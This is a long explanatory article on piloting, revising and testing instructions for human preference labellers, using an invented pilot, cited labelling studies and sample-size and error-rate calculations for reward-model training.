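The error rate estimated from agreement is too low if some pairs are much harder than others. Suppose labellers are always right on 46 per cent of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. They will agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, or 73 per cent overall, but their average error rate will be 27 per cent. Differences in skill between labellers matter less, as long as the developer pairs labellers at random.

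Shared errors also make the estimate too low. If everyone misread the length rule on 20 of the 200 pairs and aimed for the answer the developer considers worse, they would be wrong on those pairs 84 per cent of the time. They would still agree as often as before, so the agreement figure would not show that the real error rate was 23 per cent. To check for this, somebody who knows the intended rules could label a sample of the pairs, including some on which the labellers agreed.

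The formula doesn't work with a third option such as "no difference", because two labellers can then both be wrong and still disagree.

### How teams run and document pilots

Most researchers publish little about how they prepared their labellers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published at language-technology conferences between 2018 and 2025. The papers described recruitment for 90.4 per cent of the tasks but training for only 18.7 per cent. Researchers released guidelines for 34.1 per cent, close to the 30 per cent that Ruan and colleagues found in their smaller search. Reporting improved more slowly after about 2021, and it was worse for labels used to evaluate models than for labels used to build datasets.

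Those figures cover only what papers report, so some teams may have trained labellers without mentioning it. They also don't show how many teams run pilots, because running a pilot isn't one of the 21 details that count towards the survey's reporting score. Kunilovskaya and colleagues ran a pilot for their own labelling, followed by long group discussions, and used it to refine their categories.

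Some trial rounds test the labellers instead of the instructions. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier Nvidia dataset whose labellers had to take a training course and pass preliminary assignments before joining the project. This screens out careless people, but it can also hide an ambiguous rule. If a third of the candidates fail because they read "helpful" in a different but reasonable way, the remaining labellers will agree with each other and the instructions will stay unchanged.

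The pilot in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a pretest. The researchers built seven datasets of texts and images for classification and similar tasks. For each dataset, all ten professional labellers first labelled about 50 items. The researchers looked for disagreements caused by the guidelines, shared answers to the labellers' questions with the whole group, and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten then labelled each of 1,500 items. The pilots added roughly 3,500 labels to the 52,500 in the final datasets, and the entire project cost $4,078.

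Ke and colleagues write that this process ensures that the remaining disagreements reflect real difficulty and not inconsistent readings of the rules, but they don't test that claim. Fleiss' kappa in the finished datasets ranged from 0.39, for a yes-or-no question about medical privacy, to 0.84, for sorting bills into 31 categories. Some of the low scores could still be caused by unclear guidelines. All ten labellers had judged the same pilot items, so the researchers could also have calculated agreement before the revision, but they report it only for the finished datasets.

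## Sorting the disagreements and revising the instructions

In the invented pilot, two labellers chose different answers on 54 of the 200 random pairs. Suppose the developer reads these pairs and finds that 20 of the disagreements are about length, 11 are about whether an answer should have refused the request, 9 are slips, 6 involve facts that a labeller didn't check, and 8 are matters of taste. Better wording could settle many of the 31 disagreements about length and refusals, but it would do little for the other 23.

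### How to find the cause

The developer can't tell from two conflicting labels why the labellers disagreed, and so has to ask them. A sensible first step is to show both labellers the pair again and ask whether they would make the same choice. If a labeller immediately sees that they pressed the wrong button, the original label was a slip, but one who switches answers and can't say why may have had no preference to begin with.

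If both labellers stand by their choices, someone who knows the rules well and has time to check facts should also label the pair. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) distinguishes difficult items, which an expert can resolve, from ambiguous ones, where even an expert can't tell what the instructions require.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Can new wording fix it? |
|---|---|---|
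| Missing rule | The expert can't find a rule that applies either | Yes |
| Unclear rule | Both labellers relied on the same rule and chose differently | Yes |
| Slip | The labeller corrects it at once, or spent only seconds on the pair | No, but shorter sessions may help |
| Missing knowledge | The expert settles it under the existing rules by checking a fact | Rarely; labellers need time, search tools or training |
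| No real preference | The labeller's choice changes on repeats, for no reason they can give | No; leave such items out |
| Real difference in values | Both understood the rules, and both keep to their choice for a stated reason | Only by overruling one of them |

It's easier to tell a missing rule from an unclear one if labellers record which rule they used. *Let Guidelines Guide You* proposes storing the guidelines a labeller applied with every label. That may be too slow for full collection, but in a pilot the developer could give labellers a short menu of rules with a "none of these" option.

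Annotators' comments also help sort disagreements. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), researchers collected preference pairs whose original label looked wrong or on which their own annotators disagreed. They gave each pair a short code based on the annotators' notes, then grouped the codes into six sources of unreliable feedback. These included plain mistakes, a lack of context, and different criteria, such as a preference for a more casual tone. Annotators usually left the note blank when a mistake was obvious.

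Disagreements caused by unchecked facts are easy to misclassify. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that how assertive an answer sounds affects how many factual errors people see in it. A labeller may therefore pick a confident but false answer and say it was clearer, and the developer may mistake the disagreement for a difference in taste. Adding "check the facts" to the instructions won't help much if the time limit is too short for labellers to look anything up.

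Some disagreements have more than one cause. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the labellers, and points out that different groups of people can read ambiguous text in systematically different ways. The developer can note several causes for a pair but should count it only once, under the cause they would try to fix first.

### What preference labellers disagree about

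The best evidence on real preference data comes from *Diverging Preferences*, a study of two datasets with several labels per pair. Labellers preferred different answers, and at least one had more than a slight preference, on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements into ten causes.

| What the disagreement was about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
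|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

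The columns add up to more than 100 per cent because a disagreement could have several causes. In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift, and labellers split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. In a HelpSteer2 example, the user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One answer described what a PostgreSQL server does, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

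The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than errors. More than 75 per cent involved factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt. But the researchers analysed existing labels and did not question the labellers. Two people who disagree about a long answer might have different tastes, or they might have read a vague rule about length differently, and their disagreement would get the same code either way. The shares are a good guide to which rules a developer should look at first, but they don't show how many of the disagreements a rule would settle.

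Sorting disagreements by cause is partly a matter of judgement. When three of the researchers coded the same 50 disagreements from each dataset, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. A developer should have two people sort the pilot's disagreements separately before deciding which rules to rewrite.

### Difficult items, stable habits and momentary lapses

Reading every disagreement works for 54 pairs but not for 50,000. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical model that splits labelling error into three parts:

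label = true label + β + ρ + σ

Here β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is a labeller's stable tendency, and σ is a momentary lapse. Their examples come from fact-checking. Two labellers might both misjudge the claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression, because it is unclear what would count as proof (β). A labeller who knows little about medicine might be wrong about vitamin D every time (ρ). Another might correctly accept that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but reject the same claim later when tired (σ). Since labels are categories, the model adds these terms to get a tendency to label correctly, then converts that tendency into a probability, much as the Bradley-Terry formula does with scores.

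A second version adds a term, δ, for labellers who have their own stable view of the right answer, so two people can give different labels without either making a mistake.

Chew and colleagues tested the model on VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four labellers decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each choice. Two months later, they judged whether the labels and explanations, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written them.

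The results depended on what counted as an error. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus, error rates varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between labellers (0.30). The odds of a wrong label were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for the rest, which for a typical labeller means error rates of roughly 35 per cent and 6 per cent. However, the researchers called an item ambiguous if the labellers had accepted more than one label for it, so some of that gap follows from the definition.

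When an error was defined as an explanation that the labeller later rejected, the pattern reversed. Items hardly differed (0.05) and labellers differed a lot (1.19). Labellers were also less likely to reject their own explanations on ambiguous items, apparently because they had interpreted those items in their own way and held the same interpretation two months later.

Chew and colleagues conclude that this dataset reflects several coherent ways of reading the sentences more than errors around a single truth. That is a strong conclusion to draw from only four labellers. Some people were also much stricter than others when judging explanations, which could be a habit rather than a different view of the truth. The researchers concede that two labellers may agree consistently because they share a shortcut. Their evidence on lapses is even weaker. Measuring σ with the model requires repeated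 attempts by the same person, but the two "trials" in this analysis were two ways of scoring a single label.

The pilot has real repeats, so it can measure lapses more directly. It can also reveal labellers' stable habits. Each of the ten labellers gave 40 labels on the random pairs, and the average labeller was involved in about 11 of the 54 disagreements. If one of them was involved in 22, the developer should talk to that person before changing any rules. If the disagreements are spread evenly across labellers but cluster on certain kinds of pairs, the instructions are more likely to be the cause. Chew and colleagues recommend clearer guidelines and piloting the ambiguous cases for difficult items, calibration rounds for stable habits, and shorter sessions and breaks for lapses.

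There is some evidence that matching the remedy to the cause works better than treating every item alike. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, describe a procedure that measures ambiguity and disagreement separately in a first round of ratings, then adds context to some items and group discussion to others. Among the most uncertain tenth of items, ambiguity fell by 21 per cent when people rated how similar two words were and by 26 per cent when they rated the toxicity of online comments. Disagreement fell by 22 per cent on the first task and 11 per cent on the second. Some of these reductions would probably have happened anyway, because items chosen for extreme scores tend to be less extreme when people rate them again. A simulation provides stronger evidence, because giving every item the same treatment reduced one kind of uncertainty and increased the other.

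### Asking labellers to find the unclear cases

A pilot is slow to turn up unclear cases if they are rare. Pradhan and colleagues paid workers to look for them, using a three-stage procedure they call find-resolve-label. First, workers read the draft instructions and search for examples that the instructions don't settle, giving each a short name. The requester, the person who wants the labels, then picks some of these examples and decides how to label them. Finally, workers label the data with those decisions added to the instructions. If the labels are still poor, the requester can repeat the first two stages.

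The researchers tried this on Amazon's Mechanical Turk with questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?" Fifteen workers searched alone, and 60 per cent of their examples were valid, compared with 93 per cent for another 15 who could see what earlier workers had found. The number of distinct, useful examples rose only from four to five.

Some examples surprised the researchers. One worker submitted a chihuahua labelled "toy dog", which they learned is a term for small breeds. Another sent a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until they recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

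They then tested the instructions on 40 images, using three questions that could each be read in two ways. For example, a requester might want "dog" to include wolves and foxes because a self-driving car should avoid them too. Nine workers labelled each image in each condition. The averages in this table are calculated from the published figures for all six tasks.

| Added to the question | Average accuracy | "Dog", including wolves and foxes | "Fake dog", meaning animals that look like dogs |
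|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 70.1% | 47.8% |
| Random examples | 78.1% | 66.4% | 59.0% |
| Ambiguous images | 85.8% | 89.5% | 68.5% |
| Names of ambiguous cases | 89.3% | 91.0% | 79.0% |
| Both images and names | 88.6% | 87.0% | 81.8% |

Naming the kind of case worked slightly better on average than showing a picture of it, perhaps because a single picture can be a poor example of its kind. Workers also applied the rulings to cases they hadn't seen. After learning that robot dogs didn't count as dogs, nearly all rejected stuffed toys too, compared with 22 per cent of those who had seen random examples. Accuracy was lower for wolves and foxes, reaching 74 per cent at best, because workers had to recognise the animals as well as know the rule.

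The study also shows why a developer can't rely on majority votes. In the two tasks in the table, with random examples, the majority of nine workers was wrong on more than half of the ambiguous images, and collecting more labels would only have made the wrong answers look more certain.

A developer would probably see smaller gains with preference labels. The researchers deliberately chose some meanings that workers would be unlikely to guess, and they took some of the difficult test images from those the workers had found. Each image also had a right answer once the requester had chosen a meaning, whereas a rule about helpfulness still leaves room for judgement. The search stage should still be useful, because labellers could search a pool of prompts, or write their own, and submit pairs that the instructions don't settle.

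### Should a developer want labellers to agree?

Adding a rule to the instructions can make raters give the same label without changing their opinions. If two raters disagree about whether a chatbot should help with a risky request, one of them will still think the label required by the rule is wrong. Researchers disagree about when a developer should add such a rule.

The case for rules is that if the developer doesn't decide how a model should behave, its behaviour will depend on the labellers' habits, and nobody outside will know what those habits were. Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines make the chosen standard visible, so people can challenge it, but they accept that no guidelines can cover every case and that choosing the standard may sideline minority views.

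Vague instructions don't necessarily elicit labellers' own opinions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* cites InstructGPT's instruction to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One labeller might apply what they take to be company policy, another their own values, and a third what they believe most people think. The labels would then mix answers to three different questions, which may partly explain why agreement is often low.

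In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that variety in human judgement is worth preserving as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). They say people can legitimately weigh accuracy, brevity and empathy differently, and that merging their labels creates a consensus that never existed. They count misread instructions as errors that clearer guidelines can reduce, but admit that it is still hard in practice to tell these errors from legitimate differences.

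*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) objects on more practical grounds that strict rules can produce labels that are consistent but mean very little. It retells the story of UCLA researchers who developed categories for television violence and concentrated on getting coders to agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. For subjective tasks, Kraus and Kroll would rather rely on concepts that most people understand but can't define precisely.

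In Kraus and Kroll's own study, 80 people judged whether questions to a chatbot called for a subjective or value-based answer, and alpha was only 0.21. Kraus and Kroll treat this disagreement as information about users' preferences. Some of it may be, but people could also have read the definitions differently, and the study doesn't separate the two. Following their advice to preserve every disagreement also risks keeping answers from people who had no preference at all, as Ghafouri and colleagues warn.

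Both sides want to get rid of misreadings. They differ over how to treat the disagreements that remain once everybody understands the question, and the answer need not be the same for every criterion. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions and deciding for each one what the labellers are there to do. High agreement is a reasonable goal when they are applying the developer's policy or reporting facts, but not when they represent the views of a population.

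This seems right for the pilot too. The developer has a policy on length and needs one on refusals, so it makes sense to write rules for both. One of the eight disagreements about taste might be over two poems about autumn. No policy applies there, and a rule such as "prefer poems that rhyme" would raise agreement for no good reason, so the developer should keep both labels for pairs like this. Keeping individual labels is useful even where a rule applies. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling and records the dissenting opinions.

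### Two new rules for the pilot

The 20 disagreements about length mostly come from the two faults that the interviews and the second desk review exposed. "If both are good" can mean "equally good" or "good enough", and the rule clashes with the "no difference" option. The 11 disagreements about refusals arise because the current draft requires labellers to reject the more helpful answer if it is "more harmful", without specifying how much more. Suppose a user has lost the key to their garden shed. One answer explains how to remove the lock, and the other refuses because a burglar could use the advice. The first answer is slightly more harmful, so a labeller who follows the draft exactly has to choose the refusal.

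The developer replaces the sentences about length and "no difference" with the first rule below, and adds the second:

> Decide which answer is more useful before you look at length. Choose the shorter answer only if both are equally useful. Mark "no difference" only if they are also about the same length. If one answer refuses and the other helps, choose the one that helps unless it would make serious harm to someone much more likely.

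The instructions should say that the second rule is an exception to the general rule about harm. Following Pradhan and colleagues, the developer also adds a few rulings, each with a short name. The wool jumper example illustrates "useful warning", where labellers should choose the longer answer, while "padding" has an example where they should choose the shorter one. The garden shed is the example for "everyday risk". Labellers need these examples because "useful", "serious" and "much" still leave room for judgement.

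The rules probably won't settle all 31 disagreements. If they settled 14 and changed nothing else, labellers would agree on 160 of the 200 pairs, raising agreement from 73 to 80 per cent. Even if the rules settled all 31, agreement would reach only 89 per cent, because the slips, unchecked facts and differences in taste would remain. Relabelling the same 31 pairs wouldn't prove that the rules worked, since some of those labels would match the second time even under the old wording.

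A worse rule could easily produce higher agreement. If the developer told labellers to choose the answer with fewer words whenever both are acceptable, they could settle all 20 disagreements about length by counting words. Agreement would rise to 83 per cent without any rule on refusals. But labellers would also almost unanimously choose the answer that leaves out the warning about hot water and bleach.

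## Testing the revised instructions against the old ones

The developer now has two new rules and hopes they will raise agreement from 73 to about 80 per cent. Giving the same ten labellers the same 200 pairs again would be the quickest check, but agreement would probably rise for reasons that might have little to do with the new wording. The labellers have had practice, they may remember some of the pairs, and the developer has spent days asking them why they disagreed. Some pairs, such as the one about the wool jumper, now appear in the instructions with the correct choice beside them.

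Comparing a new pilot with the old one rarely isolates the effect of the wording, because other things usually change too. When Nvidia's first labels for *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated answers, showed low agreement, the researchers and their vendor clarified how the guidelines applied to edge cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear. Kappa for helpfulness eventually reached 0.706. But they also removed labellers who often disagreed with the others, and kept only the three closest labels out of as many as five. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the clarifications contributed.

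*Diverging Preferences* reports a kappa of only 0.389 for the same dataset. That figure is for preferences inferred from the gap between two answers' scores, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference is a good reason not to credit the whole 0.706 to better wording.

### How to run a split-sample test

A split-sample test rules out most of these explanations. The developer recruits labellers who have seen neither version, assigns each at random to the old or the new instructions, and gives both groups the same new pairs over the same few days. Practice, tiredness and difficult pairs then affect both groups about equally, so a difference between the groups' results comes from the wording or chance.

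The test should use pairs that did not appear in the interviews, the pilot or the examples. Otherwise it shows only that the new rules settle the cases the developer wrote them for. Both groups should have the usual pay and time limits, and no extra help. OpenAI's researchers answered InstructGPT labellers' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, according to a passage quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. During a test, an answer posted in such a room would reach both groups and hide part of the difference between the two versions.

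Besides measuring agreement between raters, the developer should personally label some of the test pairs before seeing anyone else's choices, then compare both groups' labels with these reference labels. OpenAI screened InstructGPT labelers partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' own rankings, and a developer can test instructions in the same way. This comparison would help catch a rule such as "choose the answer with fewer words", which raises agreement but moves labels away from what the developer wanted.

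Asking labellers what they took "equally useful" to mean would show whether the new wording changed their understanding. The question should come after the last pair, so that it can't influence any labels.

If agreement rises, a test of two versions won't show which of the two new rules was responsible. Researchers often solve this by varying several features at once. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven language models labelled 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, which combined three ways of asking two questions, two ways of presenting the tweets, and whether a confidence score was included. The developer could similarly write four versions: the old draft, the draft with the length rule, the draft with the refusal rule, and the draft with both. Each rule would then go to half of the labellers. The test may need more pairs, though, because each rule alone will have a smaller effect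 than the two together.

### How many pairs the test needs

Let p₁ be the agreement rate under the old instructions and p₂ the rate under the new ones. The usual approximation for the number of pairs per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the two versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, so it will detect a real improvement of this size four times out of five. With p₁ at 0.73 and p₂ at 0.80, n is 7.84 × 0.357 / 0.0049, or about 570.

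Each pair needs two labels, so the test takes about 2,300 labels in total. At five minutes a label, that is 190 hours, or about $9,500 at $50 an hour. This is roughly 2 per cent of a $500,000 labelling contract, and if the new version does better, its half of the labels can go into the training data.

A smaller test, with 200 pairs per version, would have only a 38 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, so the developer might abandon rules that work. Detecting an improvement half as large, from 73 to 76.5 per cent, would take about 2,400 pairs per version.

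The best way to save labels is to test mainly on pairs that the new rules cover. Suppose the rules on length and refusals apply to 80 of the pilot's 200 random pairs, and labellers disagreed on 31 of those, which puts agreement at 61 per cent. If the new rules settle 14 of the disagreements, agreement on these pairs rises to 79 per cent, and about 100 such pairs per version are enough to detect the change. The developer has to select the pairs before seeing any labels. A smaller random sample is useful for checking that the new rules haven't made other pairs worse.

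Giving both groups the same pairs also reduces the number of pairs needed, because a hard pair is hard for everyone. The formula doesn't include this effect. Suppose labellers always agree on easy pairs and choose at random on hard ones, and the new rules turn some hard pairs into easy ones. About 420 pairs would then be enough, instead of 570.

The number of labellers matters as much as the number of pairs. One careless or unusually strict person affects every pair they label, so 114 labels from one person tell the developer less than 114 labels from different people. Survey researchers estimate how much larger a sample must be with this formula:

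design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same person. If ten people per version give 114 labels each and ρ is only 0.01, the design effect is 2.13, so the test needs about twice as many labels. If 57 people per version give 20 labels each, the design effect is 1.19. These figures are only a guide, because each agreement involves two people. People who label only 20 pairs also remain beginners, so a test with many of them may miss problems that appear later.

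### What survey researchers found when they tested revisions

Survey researchers have fairly good evidence that cognitive interviews find real problems, and weaker evidence that the rewritten questions produce better data. Willis and Schechter (1997) revised five questions after interviews and predicted how answers to the old and new versions would differ. Surveys in three settings confirmed the predictions for four of the five questions. But a change in the expected direction doesn't prove that the new answers are more accurate.

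Forsyth and colleagues (2004) compared old and new versions of 12 questions in a telephone survey. The original questions that had looked worst in pretesting did cause problems. For example, more people failed to answer those that the pretest had marked as sensitive or hard to remember. With the revised questions, interviewers reported fewer problems for respondents but more for themselves, such as difficulty reading the questions aloud. Fewer questions went unanswered, but that drop could have been due to chance. Forsyth and colleagues had also used expert reviews and other methods to find the faults, so the results can't be attributed to the pretest interviews alone.

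A later German experiment looked more closely at a single question, which asked people to rate their financial knowledge from 1 to 7. In ten interviews, some people took this to mean knowledge of stock markets and others household budgeting, and those who thought of stock markets rated themselves lower. The researchers added a definition that covered both meanings. They then randomly gave 2,200 people the old or new version in a web survey and asked them afterwards what they had considered.

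The test confirmed the problem found in the interviews. With the old version, 26 per cent of respondents thought mainly of complex financial topics and rated themselves 3.74 on average, while 38 per cent thought mainly of their own finances and rated themselves 4.52. Another 34 per cent thought of both, as the researchers intended.

The definition did little to fix this. The share of people who thought of both meanings did not change significantly. More people thought mainly of their own finances, which took up most of the definition, and the average rating rose slightly, from 4.28 to 4.42. A better measure of financial knowledge should also be more closely related to people's financial behaviour and life satisfaction. The researchers found slightly stronger links to both with the new version, but the differences were not significant.

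Some respondents may have skipped the definition, and two separate questions might have worked better. One failed revision is weak evidence about revisions in general, but the way it failed is relevant to labelling. The developer's new rule mentions length three times, so labellers who had never thought about length may start to consider it. The test should therefore include pairs in which the longer answer is clearly better, and compare how often each group chooses the shorter one.

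### Labelling experiments with clearer or longer instructions

The largest improvement from clarifying labelling instructions comes from a study with a weak design. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students classified 100 American documents from Cold War crises as mainly about an adversary's politics or mainly about military matters. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was about 0.27. One of them then wrote more detailed instructions, and alpha rose to 0.64 when the same three people classified the same documents again. Practice and expectations may explain part of the gain, because the students had already seen the documents, were the study's own authors, and expected clearer rules to raise agreement.

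Thirteen language models also classified the documents under both versions, and most of the recent ones agreed more with the students under the new instructions. The increase can't be due to practice, since the models had no memory of the first round. But the students' labels had also become more consistent, which made them easier to match. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

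The researchers also ran a split-sample test, randomly giving 10 crowdworkers the old instructions and 12 the new ones. Everyone classified the same 20 documents.

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two workers' labels differ | 42% | 29% |
| Agreement with the three students | 60% | 66% |

The fall in disagreement was statistically significant, but the rise in agreement with the students was not. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 17. Workers became more consistent without clearly getting closer to the intended labels. A new rule that misled most of them in the same way would have the same effect, but the test was too small to show whether this happened. The significance tests also treated the 20 documents as the sample and did not account for chance differences between the groups of workers, which matter with groups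 this small.

It isn't clear what caused the improvement, either. The researchers describe the changes as clearer definitions and more explicit rules, but the two versions they print differ mainly by four worked examples.

A much larger experiment gives better evidence that specific rules help. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) asked 307 people to decide whether building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for wheelchair users. They randomly gave each person one of three sets of instructions. The vague version, which they call a standard, required only that wheelchair users be able to enter without help. The full rules allowed a doorstep of up to 2 cm and required ramps to have a handrail. The incomplete rules mentioned small doorsteps and ramps but left out the height limit and the handrail.

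| Instructions | Accuracy | Images people had trouble with | Said the instructions "helped a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rules | 85.6% | 14 | 56% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | 16 | 40% |
| Vague standard | 74.9% | 18 | 43% |

Most of the gain came from details that the incomplete rules left out. Laux and colleagues also offered half of the participants a £3 bonus for accuracy, on top of £4.50. The bonus raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. The most accurate group, which had both the full rules and the bonus, reached 86.7 per cent. The full rules slowed people down by about 15 per cent compared with the standard. The experiment had no time limit, so labellers on a timer might benefit less.

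The comparison favours the full rules because one of the researchers had used them to decide which answers were correct. Raters given the vague standard couldn't have known that a ramp without a handrail counted as a barrier. Laux and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that differing interpretations are undesirable when the subject is accessibility. That is a fair reply if a developer wants everyone to apply one standard. The result therefore shows that people follow a definition better when they can read it, but it doesn't show whether the definition is good.

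Adding more text doesn't always help. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 people from five labelling providers mark medical instruments in 14,040 surgical images. Some got a short text, some got a longer one with fuller descriptions, counterexamples and unusual cases, and some got the longer text with pictures. The longer text alone made no significant difference. Adding pictures to it cut severe errors by 34 per cent at the median provider, mostly on difficult images. The professional labellers had expected both changes to help, so asking labellers for their opinion of new instructions can't replace testing them.

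Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, found less benefit from examples. Workers marked the words in a text that supported a given answer, such as the verdict of a film review. On film reviews, workers agreed most under a precise rule, which was to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer. The rule had no such advantage on a set of common-sense questions, where agreement was already higher.

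Vague instructions with four worked examples did not raise agreement on the film reviews, but the examples changed what workers marked. They marked 45 per cent of the words after seeing examples with long phrases, and 36 per cent after seeing examples with single words. Those examples showed a style of marking, whereas the pictures in the surgical study included rare cases.

These experiments suggest that instructions for preference labels should add details that decide real cases and leave out general explanations. "Choose the shorter answer only if both are equally useful" resembles the incomplete rules about doorsteps, because labellers still have to decide what "equally useful" means. The named rulings, such as "useful warning" and "everyday risk", supply some of the missing detail and are quick to read, as Pradhan and colleagues' named cases were. A worked preference example takes much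 longer to take in than a picture, because it contains a prompt and two whole answers.

Preference labels will probably improve less than the wheelchair labels did, because a labeller can look for a handrail but has to judge whether a warning is useful.

### Training a model on each version's labels

Better agreement matters to a developer only if it leads to a better model, so the most complete test is to train a model on each version's labels. Kern and colleagues show how in *Annotation Sensitivity*, an experiment with five screen designs for marking hate speech and offensive language. Under each design, three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets, and the five designs together produced 44,900 sets of labels from 917 people. The researchers then trained language models on each design's labels, repeated the training ten times with different random starting points, and tested the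 models on new tweets labelled under all five designs.

Testing across designs matters because a model could do well on labels from its own design just by learning that design's quirks. Models in this experiment did not gain this advantage. The design that put both questions on one screen produced the worst models for offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of 77.2 per cent against 79.2 to 80.2 per cent for the others, but its models for hate speech ranked in the middle. A developer who tested only one of the two judgements could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

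The experiment can't show which design produced the most accurate labels, because the researchers did not treat any set of labels as correct. Majority labels from different designs often disagreed, with an alpha between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. A developer with a written policy is better able to judge accuracy, because someone who knows the policy can provide reference labels for the test.

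Experiments that train on preference data are rarer, but one gives a reason to be careful with long guidelines. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare answers under several sets of instructions, then trained a separate model on 30,000 of the resulting pairs from each set. The model trained on labels from basic instructions averaged 41.5 out of 100 on five benchmarks. General guidelines left the score almost unchanged at 41.3. When the labelling model also had to explain its choices, the score was 41.2 with general guidelines and 40.3 with detailed guidelines for each task.

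These differences are small next to the overall gain from training, since the model started at 34.0. He and colleagues suspect that detailed checklists narrowed the labelling model's judgement. But other language models had written those checklists, and nobody had revised them in response to people's misreadings. The benchmarks also measured general ability, so they wouldn't show whether the labels followed a developer's policy on refusals, for example.

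The closest experiment with human labellers is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models. When labellers saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and notes about each item, and more than twice that when they could use search tools as well. Search tools seem to have helped these labellers more than the guidelines and notes did. The experiment introduced the guidelines and notes together, so their separate effects are unknown, and it did not compare guidelines from before and after a pilot.

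No published trial seems to have compared preference labels collected under the old and revised instructions and then trained a reward model on each set. Such a trial would be fairly simple to design. A team would draft instructions, keep one copy unchanged, and revise another after interviews and a pilot batch. It would randomly assign new labellers to one version or the other and train several reward models on each set of labels. It would then score all the models on pairs labelled by someone who knew the policy but had seen neither version.

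The team would have to repeat this with several drafts. With only one draft, a good result could mean that piloting works or that the draft was unusually bad. A poor result could come from a single clumsy revision, as may have happened with the German question about financial knowledge.

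## What cleaner labels are worth to a reward model

Without such a trial, a developer can only estimate how much better instructions would improve a reward model. In the invented pilot, agreement of 73 per cent implied that about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong. If the new rules raise agreement to 80 per cent, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 11 per cent.

### How wrong labels shrink the scores

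Suppose that labellers who made no mistakes would choose answer A over answer B 90 per cent of the time, but real labellers reverse a share e of their labels at random. A then wins whenever somebody prefers it and records that correctly, or prefers B and records A by mistake:

observed rate = (1 − e) × true rate + e × (1 − true rate) = e + (1 − 2e) × true rate

The true 90 per cent looks like 77 per cent under the old instructions, where e is 0.16, and 81 per cent under the new ones, where e is 0.11. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these rates into gaps between the two answers' scores. The gap would be 2.20 without errors, but it shrinks to 1.22 under the old instructions and 1.46 under the new ones. The new instructions therefore recover about a quarter of what the errors removed.

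Answer A still scores higher in both cases. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, random errors don't change which answer the reward model scores higher, but they shrink the gap between the scores. When 16 per cent of labels are wrong, even a unanimous preference looks like 84 per cent agreement, so no gap can exceed 1.66, and a dangerous answer may score only a little lower than a clumsy one.

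A developer can make up for random errors by buying more labels. For answers of similar quality, the number needed is roughly proportional to 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is each rater's error rate. This equals 1 / (2 × agreement − 1). A reward model would need about 30 per cent more labels at 73 per cent agreement than at 80 per cent to learn as much. On a $500,000 contract, the new rules would be worth about $150,000 if the higher agreement comes from fewer errors.

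### More labels or better instructions

The developer could also keep the old instructions, collect three labels for every pair and use the majority label. If each label is wrong with probability e and errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³.

| Share of wrong labels | One label per pair | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 16% | 7% |
| New instructions | 11% | 3.5% |
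| Pairs affected by a rule that 80% of labellers misread | 80% | 90% |

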